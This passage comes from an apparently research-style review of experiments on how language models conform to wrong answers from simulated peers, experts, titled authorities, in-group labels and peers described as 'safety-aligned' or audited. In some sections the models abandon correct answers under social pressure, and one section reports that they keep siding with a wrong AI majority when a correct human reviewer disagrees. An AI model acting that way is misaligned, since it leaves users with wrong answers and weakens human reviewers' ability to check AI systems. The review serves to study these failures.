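But this dissenter is a poor counterpart to Asch's partner, because he was wrong in all five earlier rounds. On a yes/no question, disagreement with the group from someone who is always wrong is the same evidence as agreement from someone who is always right. If a subject thinks that each majority member is right six times out of seven and the dissenter once in seven, each majority vote for the wrong answer multiplies the odds of that answer by six, and so does the dissenter's vote for the correct answer. Replacing a majority member with this dissenter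 should make no difference on such questions.

Past accuracy therefore explains why the dissenter did not help, but it does not explain the harm. GPT-4o reacted differently, with its rate in Trust falling from 37.9 to 17.3 per cent as the majority shrank from six to three.

Even without the history, BenchForm varies majority size differently from Asch. Asch's majority of three was unanimous and produced almost the full effect. In BenchForm, a majority size of three means that the peers are evenly split, with three dissenters. Reducing the majority from six to five moves one vote to the other side, which breaks unanimity and cuts the lead from six votes to four. Further reductions cut the lead to two and then to zero.

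An appendix reports a version much closer to Asch's partner experiment. The peers answer only once, the majority is wrong, and its members are chosen at random. Here the size of the majority had very little effect on Llama 3 70B but a large one on Qwen2 72B. Llama 3 70B had less room to improve, since it got only 14.7 per cent of its solved questions wrong with six unanimous peers, against 28.9 per cent for Qwen2 72B. Still, the large change in Llama 3 70B disappears without the earlier rounds.

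Some models in BenchForm seem to treat peers' votes for an answer as evidence against it. On yes/no questions about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, Llama 3.1 70B was right 57.7 per cent of the time alone, 96.7 per cent with six wrong peers and 8.3 per cent with six correct ones. An ally could make such a model less likely to answer correctly. This cannot be a fixed trait of the model, because it was also one of the four large models that yielded slightly less with an ally in Soffer and colleagues' experiment.

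### Groups split between correct and wrong answers

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu compared unanimous groups with a heavily divided one. They tested four models with 7B to 9B parameters on 2,500 questions from seven datasets. Each model answered alone, then saw six peers' answers and answered again, with its original answer still in the chat. In the divided group, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

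When all six peers agreed on one wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9 per cent of their correct answers. They abandoned 15.6 per cent when three peers gave the correct answer and no two of the others gave the same wrong one. This is a large fall, but the divided group both added three allies and broke up the wrong majority, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. A model that only counted votes would also keep the correct answer in the divided group, because it had the most votes.

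The individual models differ enormously. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong:

| Subject model | Six unanimous wrong peers | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6 | 17.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4 | 10.5 |

Qwen2.5 7B behaves much like a model that counts votes. It follows the group almost every time when the group is unanimous and wrong, and hardly ever leaves the correct answer when that answer has the most votes. Mistral 7B abandons half of its correct answers even when the votes favour them. Much of this is probably instability rather than conformity, because Mistral 7B also changed 44.3 per cent of its answers when all six peers said only that they were unsure. In the same condition, Llama 3.1 8B changed 44.0 per cent and Qwen2.5 7B changed 7.4 per cent.

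Dissent also makes models less likely to correct their mistakes when the majority is right. The models corrected 51.5 per cent of their initial mistakes when six peers unanimously gave the correct answer, but only 32.7 per cent when the group was divided. In Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 98.2 to 55.6 per cent. Adding a dissenter to every discussion would therefore protect some correct answers but also prevent some corrections.

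Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a divided group, unanimous wrong peers increased harmful changes by 47.3 points, while unanimous correct peers increased helpful changes by 18.8 points. They point out that the questions a model initially gets wrong are probably harder, which could explain part of the gap.

The baseline may explain much of the rest, since the divided group already favours the correct answer by two votes. Replacing it with six wrong peers turns that lead into a deficit of six, a change of eight votes. Replacing it with six correct peers raises the lead to six, a change of only four. A model that just counted votes would therefore shift twice as far in response to the wrong group as to the correct one.

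The regression reported by Qu and colleagues fits this surprisingly well. Unanimous wrong peers multiplied the odds of a harmful change by 28.5, and unanimous correct peers multiplied the odds of a helpful one by 5.2. On a log scale, where each vote should add the same amount, the first effect is almost exactly twice the second. The fit may be partly coincidence, because the ratio varies a lot between the four models. In Mistral 7B the asymmetry is reversed, and harmful changes rose by 9.6 points while helpful ones rose by 15.5. A baseline with equal support for one correct and one wrong answer would give a fairer comparison.

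### Which conflicts come from the designs

Differences in vote counts explain several of the apparent contradictions. Soffer and colleagues changed one vote in seven, while Qu and colleagues replaced a unanimous wrong group with one that favoured the correct answer. Qwen2.5 7B, which was tested in both experiments, yielded more with a single ally but almost never left an answer that had the most votes. These results are compatible because six of the seven peers were still wrong in the single-ally experiment.

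The studies' findings are harder to reconcile on how much models conform before anyone dissents. When its peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 95.5 per cent of its correct answers in Qu and colleagues' experiment, but its conformity rate was no higher than 16.9 per cent in Soffer and colleagues' study. The gap is similar for its predecessor, Qwen2 7B. In BenchForm's single-round version, it gave wrong answers to about 95 per cent of the questions it could otherwise solve, yet it was one of the more resistant models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

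The peers speak in sentences in the two experiments with very high conformity rates, but mostly give bare answers in the other two. Zhu and colleagues found that sentences increase conformity. The questions also differ, and Qu and colleagues ask the model to reconsider an answer it has already given. None of the studies varies all of these things, so it is unclear which matters most. But an ally can reduce conformity by far more in a model that follows the group 95 per cent of the time than in one that follows it 15 per cent of the time, so the size of the ally's effect is difficult to compare across studies.

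The design differences do not fully explain why a wrong dissenter helped some models when a correct ally did not. Zhu and colleagues found that a wrong dissenter clearly reduced conformity in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Soffer and colleagues tested both models too, and found that medium-sized models outside the Qwen family, including these two, changed little on average when one peer gave the correct answer. If models simply counted votes, the ally should have helped more, because only the ally adds a vote for the right answer. The questions and prompts differed between the experiments, and the dissenter's position in the list could matter if the effect comes from interrupting a repeated answer. It is also unclear why one ally increased conformity in some cases, at least in Qwen2.5 7B, where the effect is too large to dismiss easily as noise.

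## Peers described as experts, ordinary people or AI systems

Most prompts in the dissent experiments give little information about who the peers are. Other experiments change only the source label, attributing the same wrong answer to nine experts in one prompt and to nine friends or nine language models in another.

Research on people suggests that a peer's label should affect conformity. Bajaj and Tiganj cite work going back to Hovland and Weiss in 1951, which found that people give more weight to sources they consider expert or trustworthy. Latané's social impact theory includes the same idea as the "strength" of a source. In 1959 the psychologists French and Raven distinguished expert power from legitimate power, which comes from a person's position. An expert's answer is evidence about what is true, whereas a superior's answer may just be one that subordinates are supposed to accept.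 The labels in the experiments on language models mix these two kinds of power.

### Experts, friends and other language models

Bajaj and Tiganj took 300 yes/no questions from each of three datasets. BoolQ questions come with a passage to read, StrategyQA questions need several unstated reasoning steps, and ETHICS questions ask for moral judgments. After each question, the prompt adds a sentence such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". The number of peers is 1, 3, 5 or 9, and they are described as domain experts, friends or other LLMs. The stated answer is randomly set to be right half the time for every label, so the experts in this experiment are no more reliable than the friends.

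With nine wrong peers, the four subject models gave the peers' answer this often, in per cent:

| | BoolQ | StrategyQA | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peers (range across the models) | 10–12 | 4–11 | 13–38 |
| Nine other LLMs | 16.0 | 15.5 | 38.7 |
| Nine experts | 36.5 | 39.0 | 63.9 |

On every dataset, the rate of harmful conformity with peers described as friends was within about two points of the rate with peers described as LLMs. This measure includes the errors the models make when they answer alone, shown in the first row. On BoolQ, nine wrong peers therefore raise the error rate by only about 5 points when described as LLMs, but by about 25 when described as experts.

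In a regression on all the trials, calling the peers experts instead of LLMs multiplied the odds that a model gave their answer by 2.7 (a coefficient of 1.00), while calling them friends had no reliable effect (0.066). Group size appeared to matter less, with a coefficient of 0.155 for its logarithm. If that is the natural logarithm, going from one peer to nine multiplied the odds by 1.4. This comparison is approximate because the regression also includes interactions between these factors, whose values Bajaj and Tiganj do not report. Stating the number of peers instead of listing them may also weaken the effect of group size.

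Llama 3.3 70B's probabilities show a difference between peer types that is mostly not visible in its answers. On BoolQ, nine wrong experts raised the log-odds of their answer relative to the correct one by 7.97, nine LLMs by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. These increases multiply the odds by about 2,900, 40 and 10, respectively. So Llama did respond less to friends than to LLMs, at least on this dataset.

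Bajaj and Tiganj conclude that models favour human experts over other LLMs. However, the two groups differ in expertise as well as in being human, and the results for friends show that being human adds little on its own. The study did not test a group of LLMs described as experts. If that group had as much influence as the human experts, the preference would be for expertise rather than for humans.

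### One human against one language model

In their second experiment, Bajaj and Tiganj give the subject model two contradictory answers, one from a human and one from an LLM. The human is either a friend or a domain expert. Each question appears twice, once with the human right and once with the LLM right. There are only two possible answers, so one source always agrees with the answer the model gave on its own. If the model changes its answer, it must switch to the other source's answer.

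The models rarely changed their answers. When the prompt included an expert, they changed 7.1 per cent of their answers on both BoolQ and StrategyQA and 12.7 per cent on ETHICS. When it included a friend, they changed about 4 per cent on the first two and 9.5 per cent on ETHICS. With an expert, 91 per cent of the changes on BoolQ, 95 per cent on StrategyQA and 81 per cent on ETHICS were toward the expert's answer. With a friend, most changes were toward the LLM's answer, and only 40, 38 and 28 per cent, respectively, were toward the friend's.

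Percentages of a small number of changes can make the influence look larger than it is. Each human label has 2,400 trials per dataset (300 questions, four models and two arrangements), and the human contradicts the solo answer in half of them. The published figures therefore imply how often one source overturned an answer that the other source supported, in per cent:

| Source against the solo answer | Source supporting it | BoolQ | StrategyQA | ETHICS |
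|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | LLM | 13.0 | 13.4 | 20.6 |
| LLM | Expert | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Friend | LLM | 3.3 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| LLM | Friend | 4.9 | 4.9 | 13.8 |

The models change between an eighth and a fifth of their answers when a single expert disagrees, even when an LLM supports the original answer. They hardly ever change an answer that an expert supports when an LLM disagrees. Their preference for an LLM over a friend is small on BoolQ and StrategyQA, and barely distinguishable from chance on BoolQ. It is clearer on ETHICS, which is a little surprising, since a friend's moral judgment would seem to be worth at least as much as a language model's.

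The order of the answers might explain part of the result for friends. Bajaj and Tiganj print an example prompt in which the human's answer comes first and the LLM's last, and they do not mention varying the order. If they always used this order, the models may have leaned toward the most recent answer. A preference for the most recent answer could not explain the result for experts, who prevailed although their answer came first.

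Llama's probabilities also suggest that the preference for LLMs over friends is modest. When the friend was right and the LLM wrong, the log-odds moved 2.48 away from the friend's answer. When the friend was wrong and the LLM right, they hardly moved (0.09 toward the friend's answer). If a preference for the LLM were the only effect, the log-odds should have moved away from the friend's answer by similar amounts in both cases. Perhaps seeing two conflicting answers also makes Llama less certain of its own answer, which is usually correct. If so, and if the two effects add up, the loss of certainty shifts the log-odds by about 1.3 and the preference for the LLM by about 1.2.

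### Scientists, policemen and children

In tests with pictures, Bellina and colleagues replaced "participants", the usual word for the peers in their prompt, with "scientists", "judges", "policemen", "kids" or "chatbots". The models generally conformed more to scientists, judges and policemen than to participants, and less to children and chatbots. Averaged over the twelve models, the stronger sources raised conformity by about 15 per cent compared with "participants", although reactions varied between models.

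It is unclear whether the 15 per cent is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If a model's average probability of choosing the wrong option were 40 per cent with ordinary participants, a relative increase would bring it to 46 per cent and a rise in percentage points to 55. Either way, the effect looks smaller than in Bajaj and Tiganj's study, where describing peers as experts rather than LLMs more than doubled harmful conformity on two of the three datasets. This may be partly because many of Bellina and colleagues' models already followed large groups of ordinary participants most of the time, which left less room for a label to increase conformity.

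The label "domain expert" implies knowledge of the question, but "judge" and "policeman" imply no special skill at matching coloured squares. If models follow judges more than participants on such a task, they are responding to something broader than relevant knowledge. A judge might seem more careful or honest than a random participant, or the models may have learned from human writing that people tend to agree with such figures. According to Bellina and colleagues, people also align more with scientists, doctors and police officers than with peers or anonymous individuals, so the models shift in the same direction as people, even if the reason differs.

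The weak influence of chatbots has at least two possible explanations. Bellina and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches models to treat text from humans as more trustworthy than text from other AI systems. The label could also be evidence that an answer is less reliable, because chatbots have a reputation for making mistakes with pictures. Bajaj and Tiganj's result fits the second explanation a little better, because their questions were all text, which language models are good at, and LLMs had as much influence as friends. But the two studies used different comparison groups, friends and participants, so they do not settle the matter.

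### Titles such as "team leader"

In both of these studies, every peer in the group has the same label. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu and colleagues gave a title to only one of six peers. The peers have first names, and the titled one appears as, for example, "Jack (team leader)". The other titles are research director, senior expert, department head and principal investigator. Most of these describe a position in an organisation, and only "senior expert" explicitly refers to expertise.

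A single title had a small effect. In the divided group, the models abandoned 20.6 per cent of their correct answers, 5.0 points more than without the title, and corrected 30.4 per cent of their mistakes, 2.3 points less. The title raised the share of abandoned correct answers by only 2.1 points when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and raised the share of corrected mistakes by 2.5 points when all six were right.

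This pattern makes sense if a title acts like extra weight on one vote. The extra weight adds little when the group is unanimous, because all the votes already agree, but in a divided group it can make one of the competing answers stand out. The effect again differed between models. With six wrong peers, the title made no difference to Gemma 2 9B, but Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 85.2 per cent of its correct answers, 5.6 points more than without the title.

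Qu and colleagues then increased the number of peers with titles from one to five. The titled peers all gave one answer, and the rest all gave the opposing one. The models changed to the titled peers' answer more often as more peers had titles. With five titled peers rather than one, the models did so about 30 percentage points more often when the titled peers were right and about 28 points more often when they were wrong. Qu and colleagues take this as evidence that models follow authority labels whether or not the answer is correct.

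Each additional title also brings an additional vote, so the experiment does not show that the titles caused the rise. With one title, the titled answer loses by one vote to five, and with five titles it wins by five to one. A model that ignored titles but followed the majority would also produce a large rise. To isolate the effect of the titles, researchers would have to run the same splits without them, or keep an even split and move the titles from one side to the other. The similar rises of 30 and 28 points do show that the models were not good at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

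In CogMir, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, 2024) directly compared an authority with a group across seven models from 2023 and 2024. They used 100 easy questions that every model answered correctly when alone, such as the colour of an apple, and 100 questions without a known answer, such as the weather in Brooklyn on a day in 2027. In the group version, several people with the same educational background as the model had all chosen B. In the authority version, the prompt gave the model an inferior role and the user a superior one, described the user as an expert, and asked the question. After the model replied, the user said "as an expert" that the answer should be B and asked again.

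Most of the models followed the authority more often than the group. On the easy questions, seven unanimous wrong peers had almost no influence (conformity rates were between 0 and 7 per cent), so even a small effect of the authority would have exceeded theirs. But the two versions differ in far more than the label. The authority speaks to the model directly, while the peers only answer the question in its presence. The authority also corrects an answer the model has just given, and a user who repeats a question after getting an answer is usually hinting that it was wrong. An ordinary user who said the same thing might have had nearly as much influence, but the experiment did not test this.

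Liu and colleagues add that people typically obey authorities and groups to about the same extent, which would make the models more sensitive to status than people are. They cite no study for this claim, and it fits poorly with the research on source credibility, so I would not rely on it.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found no effect of authority on conformity to a norm. Eight models learned of the norm, and the authority behind it ranged from a few people who had mentioned it casually to an order from the executives. Average conformity varied between 80 and 88 per cent but did not rise as the authority grew stronger. Rates this high left little room for stronger authority to raise them. A norm also differs from a factual question because knowing what others expect may be enough reason to comply, regardless of their expertise.

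### Is it a mistake to follow experts?

The models in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment gave many wrong answers because they followed experts who were right only half the time. A model could not have known how reliable the experts were, because it saw each question in a separate prompt and never learned whether earlier experts had been right. It could judge them only by the word "experts" and what its training had taught it about experts. Outside the experiment, experts who all agree are usually right, so given what a model could know, it was sensible to give the label some weight.

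Whether these models gave the experts' answers too much weight depends on how reliable such experts would be in real use. On BoolQ, the models get about 11 per cent of the questions wrong alone and 36.5 per cent wrong with nine wrong experts, so wrong experts lower their accuracy by about 25 points. Correct experts can raise it by at most 11 points, by correcting every mistake. If they did, following the group as these models do would improve accuracy overall whenever the nine were right more than 70 per cent of the time. If they corrected only half of the mistakes, the threshold would be about 82 per cent. Nine experts who have read a short passage and agree on what it says are probably right more often than that.

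Llama's probabilities support the same conclusion. If it treated the nine answers as independent evidence, as in the counting rule, a total factor of 2,900 means that each expert multiplied the odds by about 2.4. That is the correct response to someone who is right 71 per cent of the time on a yes/no question. The corresponding figures are 60 per cent for an LLM and 56 per cent for a friend. These figures are low for an expert or a current language model answering a reading question. The low weight may be reasonable if nine people who agree have influenced one another, but if their answers are treated as independent, Llama underrates its peers, including the experts.

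The case for following experts is weaker when the model can check the answer itself. BoolQ supplies the relevant passage, so a model that sides with experts against a clear passage has ignored better evidence. The case is also weaker on ETHICS, where it is debatable whether anyone is a moral expert. Bajaj and Tiganj caution that "correct" there only means agreement with the dataset's moral judgments.

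A more serious problem is that anyone can write a label. In a prompt, "domain expert" may describe a real specialist or may have been added to make a wrong answer more persuasive, and the model usually cannot tell which. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, giving a safety credential to peers who gave wrong answers raised conformity from 13.3 to 23.5 per cent. Qu and colleagues recommend that systems with several AI agents give an agent more weight only for its past accuracy on the task, never for its title.

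That advice works only if models can use a record of past accuracy. Bo, Mok and Anderson tested this on eight models in mid-2024 (*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, 2026). They showed each model ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, with the actual outcomes, and asked it to bet 100 dollars on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The human was more accurate in half of the trials, so a model that followed the record would have bet on the human and the algorithm equally often.

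Most of the models bet on the algorithm too often. In the student-performance task, they chose it 69.9 per cent of the time. When Bo and colleagues called both predictors algorithms, the models favoured neither, so the bias came from the labels. Following a label was a mistake because the prompt contained direct evidence of which predictor was more reliable. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the larger models, however, mostly chose the better predictor.

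The same models expressed the opposite preference when Bo and colleagues asked them to rate their trust in each source. Across 27 tasks, with no track record given for either source, all eight rated human experts 5 to 31 points higher on average than algorithms, on a scale from 1 to 100. They rated an "LLM agent" lower than a plain "algorithm" and an "expert algorithm" higher. The last result suggests that the word "expert" raises trust in a machine too, which makes the condition missing from Bajaj and Tiganj's study more interesting.

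People were more consistent in the studies that Bo and colleagues adapted. In Castelo and colleagues' survey, participants trusted the human expert more than the algorithm in 77 per cent of the tasks. In a betting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicted better than the human. The models therefore resembled people in their stated trust but erred in the opposite direction when betting. People are an imperfect standard for sensible deference, since research on advice, which Bajaj and Tiganj also cite, finds that they can systematically give advisers too much or too little weight. Experts influence both people and models, but none of the label experiments put the same questions to people, so they can't show which of the two defers more.

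These preferences also change quickly between generations of models. In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated their experiments with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The average difference in stated trust between the human and the algorithm had almost disappeared, and the newer models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the older ones did. The newer models also bet on the better predictor much more reliably, though they still slightly preferred the algorithm. Bajaj and Tiganj's four models date from 2024 and 2025. Judging by the newer models' ratings, the gap between human experts and other LLMs may already be smaller in the models of late 2026, particularly if part of it came from a general distrust of machines.

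## When peers share the model's group

Some labels, such as "domain expert", describe how good the peers are, while others describe whether they belong to the same group as the subject model. In people, shared membership can strongly affect conformity, even when the groups are unrelated to the question.

### Group membership in people

Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990) repeated Asch's line task in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, but told each participant which group the confederates came from. The participants were psychology students, and the three confederates posed as either psychology students (the in-group) or ancient history students (the out-group). According to *Abrams et al (1990)*, a teaching page about the experiment, the confederates gave the same wrong answer in nine of the 18 trials. Some participants answered aloud after the confederates, while others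 answered in private because the experimenter had asked them to write down everyone's answers along with their own.

The average numbers of errors on the teaching page correspond to these conformity rates, in per cent:

| | In-group majority | Out-group majority |
|---|---|---|
| Answering aloud | 58 | 8 |
| Answering in private | 33 | 26 |

Participants knew the confederates' group in all four conditions, so the experiment can't show how much of the 50-point gap comes from following the in-group more and how much from following the out-group less. Soffer and colleagues describe the result as a rise from 32 per cent without group labels to 58 per cent with an in-group, but the 32 per cent is the average over all four conditions (138 of 432 answers). The percentages are also rough, because at nine answers per person, the 432 answers come from only 48 people, or about 12 per condition.

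Spears (2021) reviews the main explanation, self-categorization theory, in *Social Influence and Group Identity*. According to this theory, people treat a group they identify with as part of themselves and expect its members to see the world as they do. Disagreement within the group then makes them doubt their own judgment, so the in-group's answers inform them as well as putting pressure on them. The private answers give this explanation little support. If the participants had trusted the psychology students' judgment more, the gap should have remained when nobody could hear them. It shrank to 7 points and was not statistically significant, although a moderate difference would be easy to miss with so few people.

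Psychology students may also have had real reasons to trust each other in a psychology experiment. Psychologists remove such reasons by using minimal groups, which are based only on arbitrary labels. In *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory*, Hornsey (2008) describes a 1973 experiment in which Billig and Tajfel assigned people to groups by flipping a coin and asked them to give points to members of both groups. The participants never interacted, did not know who else was in their group and could not gain from the points they gave. People in such experiments still often favour their own group, according to *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026). Soffer and colleagues cite that paper among several in which arbitrary labels also affected how language-model agents shared resources or whom they trusted.

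### Groups of colours, species and model families

Soffer and colleagues also tested whether group labels affect conformity. They used the same twelve models, nine tasks and seven wrong peers as in their unlabelled experiment, but told the subject model its group in the instructions and added a group label to each peer's answer.

The minimal-group version assigns the model to Group Blue and the other participants to Group Blue or Group Green. Another version describes the model as an AI assistant, some participants as "AI assistants like you" and others as human. The last version identifies a Llama, Gemma or Qwen model by its family and describes its peers as either from the same family or GPT models. The statements about AI and model family are true, so the model doesn't have to play a role.

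Without labels, the average conformity rate was 13.3 per cent. With labels, the rates were:

| Groups | In-group majority | Out-group majority |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI or human | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4 | 6.9 |
| Average | 16.7 | 7.6 |

The difference in conformity between in-group and out-group majorities is the best-supported result. It averages 9.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 6.7 to 11.5) and is clear for each pair of groups. Both conditions include the same membership statement, which the unlabelled baseline lacks.

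The evidence that an in-group majority raises conformity above the baseline is weaker. The average increase is 3.5 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 6.3. For model families, the increase could be due to chance, although ten of the twelve models conformed more. Soffer and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, and the increase for the colour groups would probably not be significant after such a correction. Llama 3.2 3B lowers the averages because it conformed by far the most without labels and less with every label. Without it, the increases range from 3.8 to 4.6 points and all three are significant, but excluding an outlier after seeing the results makes this evidence somewhat less convincing.

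Out-group majorities lowered conformity when the groups were colours or model families, but the rate with human majorities, 11.8 per cent, does not differ reliably from the baseline. The reductions show that outsiders have less influence, but not that the models actively set themselves apart from outsiders, as Soffer and colleagues write when they call the effect "out-group divergence". The models had answered every question correctly alone, so the conformity rate would be near zero if peers had no influence, and the out-group rates are still above that. To detect divergence, researchers would need questions on which the model sometimes chooses the peers' answer when alone, so that it could choose that answer less often when an out-group endorses it.

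Ignoring the out-group also looks like an improvement here only because the peers are always wrong. A model that gives less weight to Group Green would presumably do the same when Group Green is right.

Oddly, the colour labels produce the largest gap even though they carry the least meaning. A preference for the word "blue" cannot explain this, because the rates changed by less than one point when Soffer and colleagues swapped the colours. They could not swap the other labels without asking the models to play a role, so those results could reflect a bias for the label "AI assistant" or against the label "GPT" rather than a preference for the model's own group. Competence is an unlikely explanation, at least for the family result. Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters followed GPT peers less than Llama peers, even though GPT models could reasonably be expected to know more.

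The models' gap was 9 points, compared with 50 points in people who answered aloud and 7 points in people who answered privately. The private condition may be the better match, because Soffer and colleagues' prompt does not mention whether the other participants will see the model's answer. The 7-point figure is too uncertain to show that models and people are equally sensitive to groups, but it undermines the claim that models are much less sensitive.

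### Nationality, ethnicity and distance

Bellina and colleagues found the same preference for the in-group in their picture tasks. They assigned the model one of ten nationalities, one of four ethnicities (European, African, Asian or Hispanic), or a group named after a random letter. Each peer's reply carried either the same label or a different one. For the 32B model whose curves they print, conformity was highest when peers shared the model's group, lower when they had no label, and lowest when they belonged to another group.

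Every model showed a statistically significant preference for the in-group when the results were averaged over the three kinds of label. Conformity rose by up to about 60 per cent, but, as with the authority labels, it is unclear whether this is a relative increase or one in percentage points. Because this figure is a maximum, it can't be compared with the average effect of the authority labels.

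Some of this may be role-play. A model given the prompt "Your nationality is Japanese" may answer as a Japanese person would be expected to, including by trusting compatriots. Soffer and colleagues report that Lei and colleagues' *Truth or Tribe* (2026), which studied agents with assigned personas, found that agents adopted wrong answers more often from sources with a similar identity. That result may also reflect role-play. The effect of the random letters is harder to explain this way because the letters come with no stereotype to imitate.

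Closeness also affected conformity when peers weren't divided into groups. Bellina and colleagues described some peers as "right here" and others as up to ten metres away, or some replies as given "right now" and others up to 20 minutes earlier. The models generally conformed more to nearer peers and more recent replies, by as much as 30 per cent, although a few of the smaller models showed no clear effect. Latané's theory predicts this, since closeness is one of its three factors. But distance doesn't make a peer worse at matching colours, so the models may respond to almost any cue that marks peers as near or far, and a group label may be one such cue.

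### A correct ally from the other group

In the unlabelled experiment, one correct ally left average conformity almost unchanged. Soffer and colleagues repeated it with labels, so that the ally belonged either to the majority's group or to the other one. These are the average conformity rates, in per cent:

| Wrong majority | No ally | In-group ally | Out-group ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 16.7 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
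| Out-group | 7.6 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

An ally with the same label as the majority makes no reliable difference, but one with the other label strengthens whatever effect the majority's label already had. Compared with when nobody dissents, the model yields 4.6 points more when an outsider gives the correct answer against the model's own group, and 2.4 points less when a member of its group contradicts a majority of outsiders.

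Research on people suggests that an in-group ally should help in both cases. Spears reports that people are usually more persuaded by a minority they see as part of their own group. In one study, David and Turner found that radical feminists influenced moderate feminists when researchers presented both as one movement, but not when they presented the radicals as an out-group. This research concerns attitudes, however, and Soffer and colleagues point out that the classic conformity experiments with group labels used only unanimous majorities. There are no equivalent results from people to compare with their table.

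One possible explanation fits the models' results in all four combinations without assuming loyalty to a group. If six AI assistants choose C and one human chooses B, each peer's label predicts its answer perfectly, and a model that has read that it is an AI assistant could continue the pattern by choosing C. If six humans choose C and one AI assistant chooses B, continuing the pattern means choosing B, which is correct. When the ally shares the majority's label, the labels don't predict the answers, and the ally has no effect.

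Soffer and colleagues are particularly concerned about cases where a human is right and several AI systems are wrong, such as when a reviewer objects to a change that AI reviewers have approved. In their experiment, a correct human raised conformity to the AI majority from 17.4 to 20.0 per cent. The evidence for this increase is weak because its confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 5.0 points. The corresponding increases for colours (6.1 points) and model families (5.2 points) are more convincing. Still, the correct human did not reduce conformity, which is worrying for anyone who relies on such a reviewer.

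### What remains when models reason

In chain-of-thought mode, the unlabelled conformity rate falls to 6.7 per cent, and the differences between groups shrink:

| Wrong majority | No ally | In-group ally | Out-group ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 8.1 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Out-group | 5.6 | 3.9 | 5.3 |

With reasoning, the models still yielded to in-group majorities 1.4 times as often as to out-group ones, down from 2.2 times without it. Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning neutralises the group effects, because neither the in-group rate of 8.1 per cent nor the out-group rate of 5.6 per cent differs significantly from the baseline. That overstates the result, since their own direct comparison of the two groups shows a clearly significant gap of 2.4 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.7.

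Reasoning removes the preference for AI peers over humans more completely than it removes the other effects. With reasoning, the models yielded to AI majorities 8.1 per cent of the time and to human majorities 7.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The gaps between colours (8.0 and 4.8 per cent) and between model families (8.1 and 4.7 per cent) remain.

Reasoning also changes the effect of a correct human among wrong AI assistants, who now lowers conformity from 8.1 to 6.9 per cent. An out-group ally now does harm only in the colour groups, where the effect is 0.6 points. The clearest remaining ally effect is that a correct in-group ally lowers conformity to a wrong out-group majority from 5.6 to 3.9 per cent.

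### Safety credentials

A blue label gives no information about whether a peer deserves trust, so Soffer and colleagues ran another experiment in which the groups differed in a credential. In one wording, participants are either "safety-aligned" systems, trained and evaluated against human safety guidelines, or "unaligned" ones. In the other, they are agents with or without a safety audit. The prompt states that the subject model has the credential, states that it lacks it, or leaves its status unmentioned. Unlike the AI and family labels, this design can separate the effect of the credential from the effect of shared group membership.

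The table gives conformity rates in per cent, averaged over the two wordings. All the models answered without reasoning.

| Wrong majority | Ally | Model has the credential | Standing unstated | Model lacks the credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With credential | None | 23.5 | 19.6 | 18.9 |
| With credential | With credential | 20.6 | 16.8 | 16.5 |
| With credential | Without | 35.8 | 28.6 | 23.8 |
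| Without credential | None | 2.9 | 6.2 | 11.8 |
| Without credential | With credential | 0.4 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| Without credential | Without | 2.9 | 6.4 | 11.4 |

The majority's credential increases conformity about twice as much as shared group membership does. When its own standing is unstated, the model conforms 13 points more to a majority with the credential than to one without it. Sharing the majority's standing adds 5 points if the majority has the credential and 9 points if it does not.

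The membership effect depends partly on the wording. A model told it is unaudited follows an audited majority almost as often as an audited model does (22.9 against 24.1 per cent). A model told it is unaligned follows an aligned majority much less often than an aligned model does (14.9 against 23.0 per cent). An agent without an audit might reasonably defer to those who passed one, but an "unaligned" system has no such reason to defer, and the word may also prompt the model to play a character who resists.

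Conformity is highest, at 35.8 per cent, when the model and the wrong majority share the credential and the one correct peer lacks it. That is 12 points higher than when no peer dissents, and slightly higher than the error rate of Asch's subjects. So a correct answer from a peer without the credential increases conformity here, even though one fewer peer is wrong.

These results also show that continuing a pattern cannot fully explain the ally effects. When the model and the correct ally both lack the credential, continuing the pattern of labels and answers would lead the model to the ally's answer, but conformity to the majority rises from 18.9 to 23.8 per cent. Conformity also rises when the model has no stated standing and therefore no label to match. This may happen because a dissenter without the credential makes the majority's credential more noticeable.

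Discounting an unaligned system makes some sense, because it might give a wrong answer on purpose. There is less reason to discount an unaudited agent, since a safety audit does not test whether an agent can solve logic puzzles. Yet an unaudited ally also raised conformity to an audited majority, from 20.0 to 27.7 per cent in models with no stated standing.

The credential can also reduce conformity to the wrong answer. When only the ally has it and the model's standing is unstated, conformity falls from 6.2 to 1.7 per cent, a reduction of almost three quarters. The partner in Asch's experiments had a similar relative effect, but conformity there was much higher to begin with.

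### Do models follow other AI systems?

The experiments seem to give conflicting results on how much influence AI peers have. In Soffer and colleagues' study, AI assistants had more influence than human participants. But chatbots had less influence than ordinary participants in Bellina and colleagues' study, and LLMs had much less influence than human experts in Bajaj and Tiganj's.

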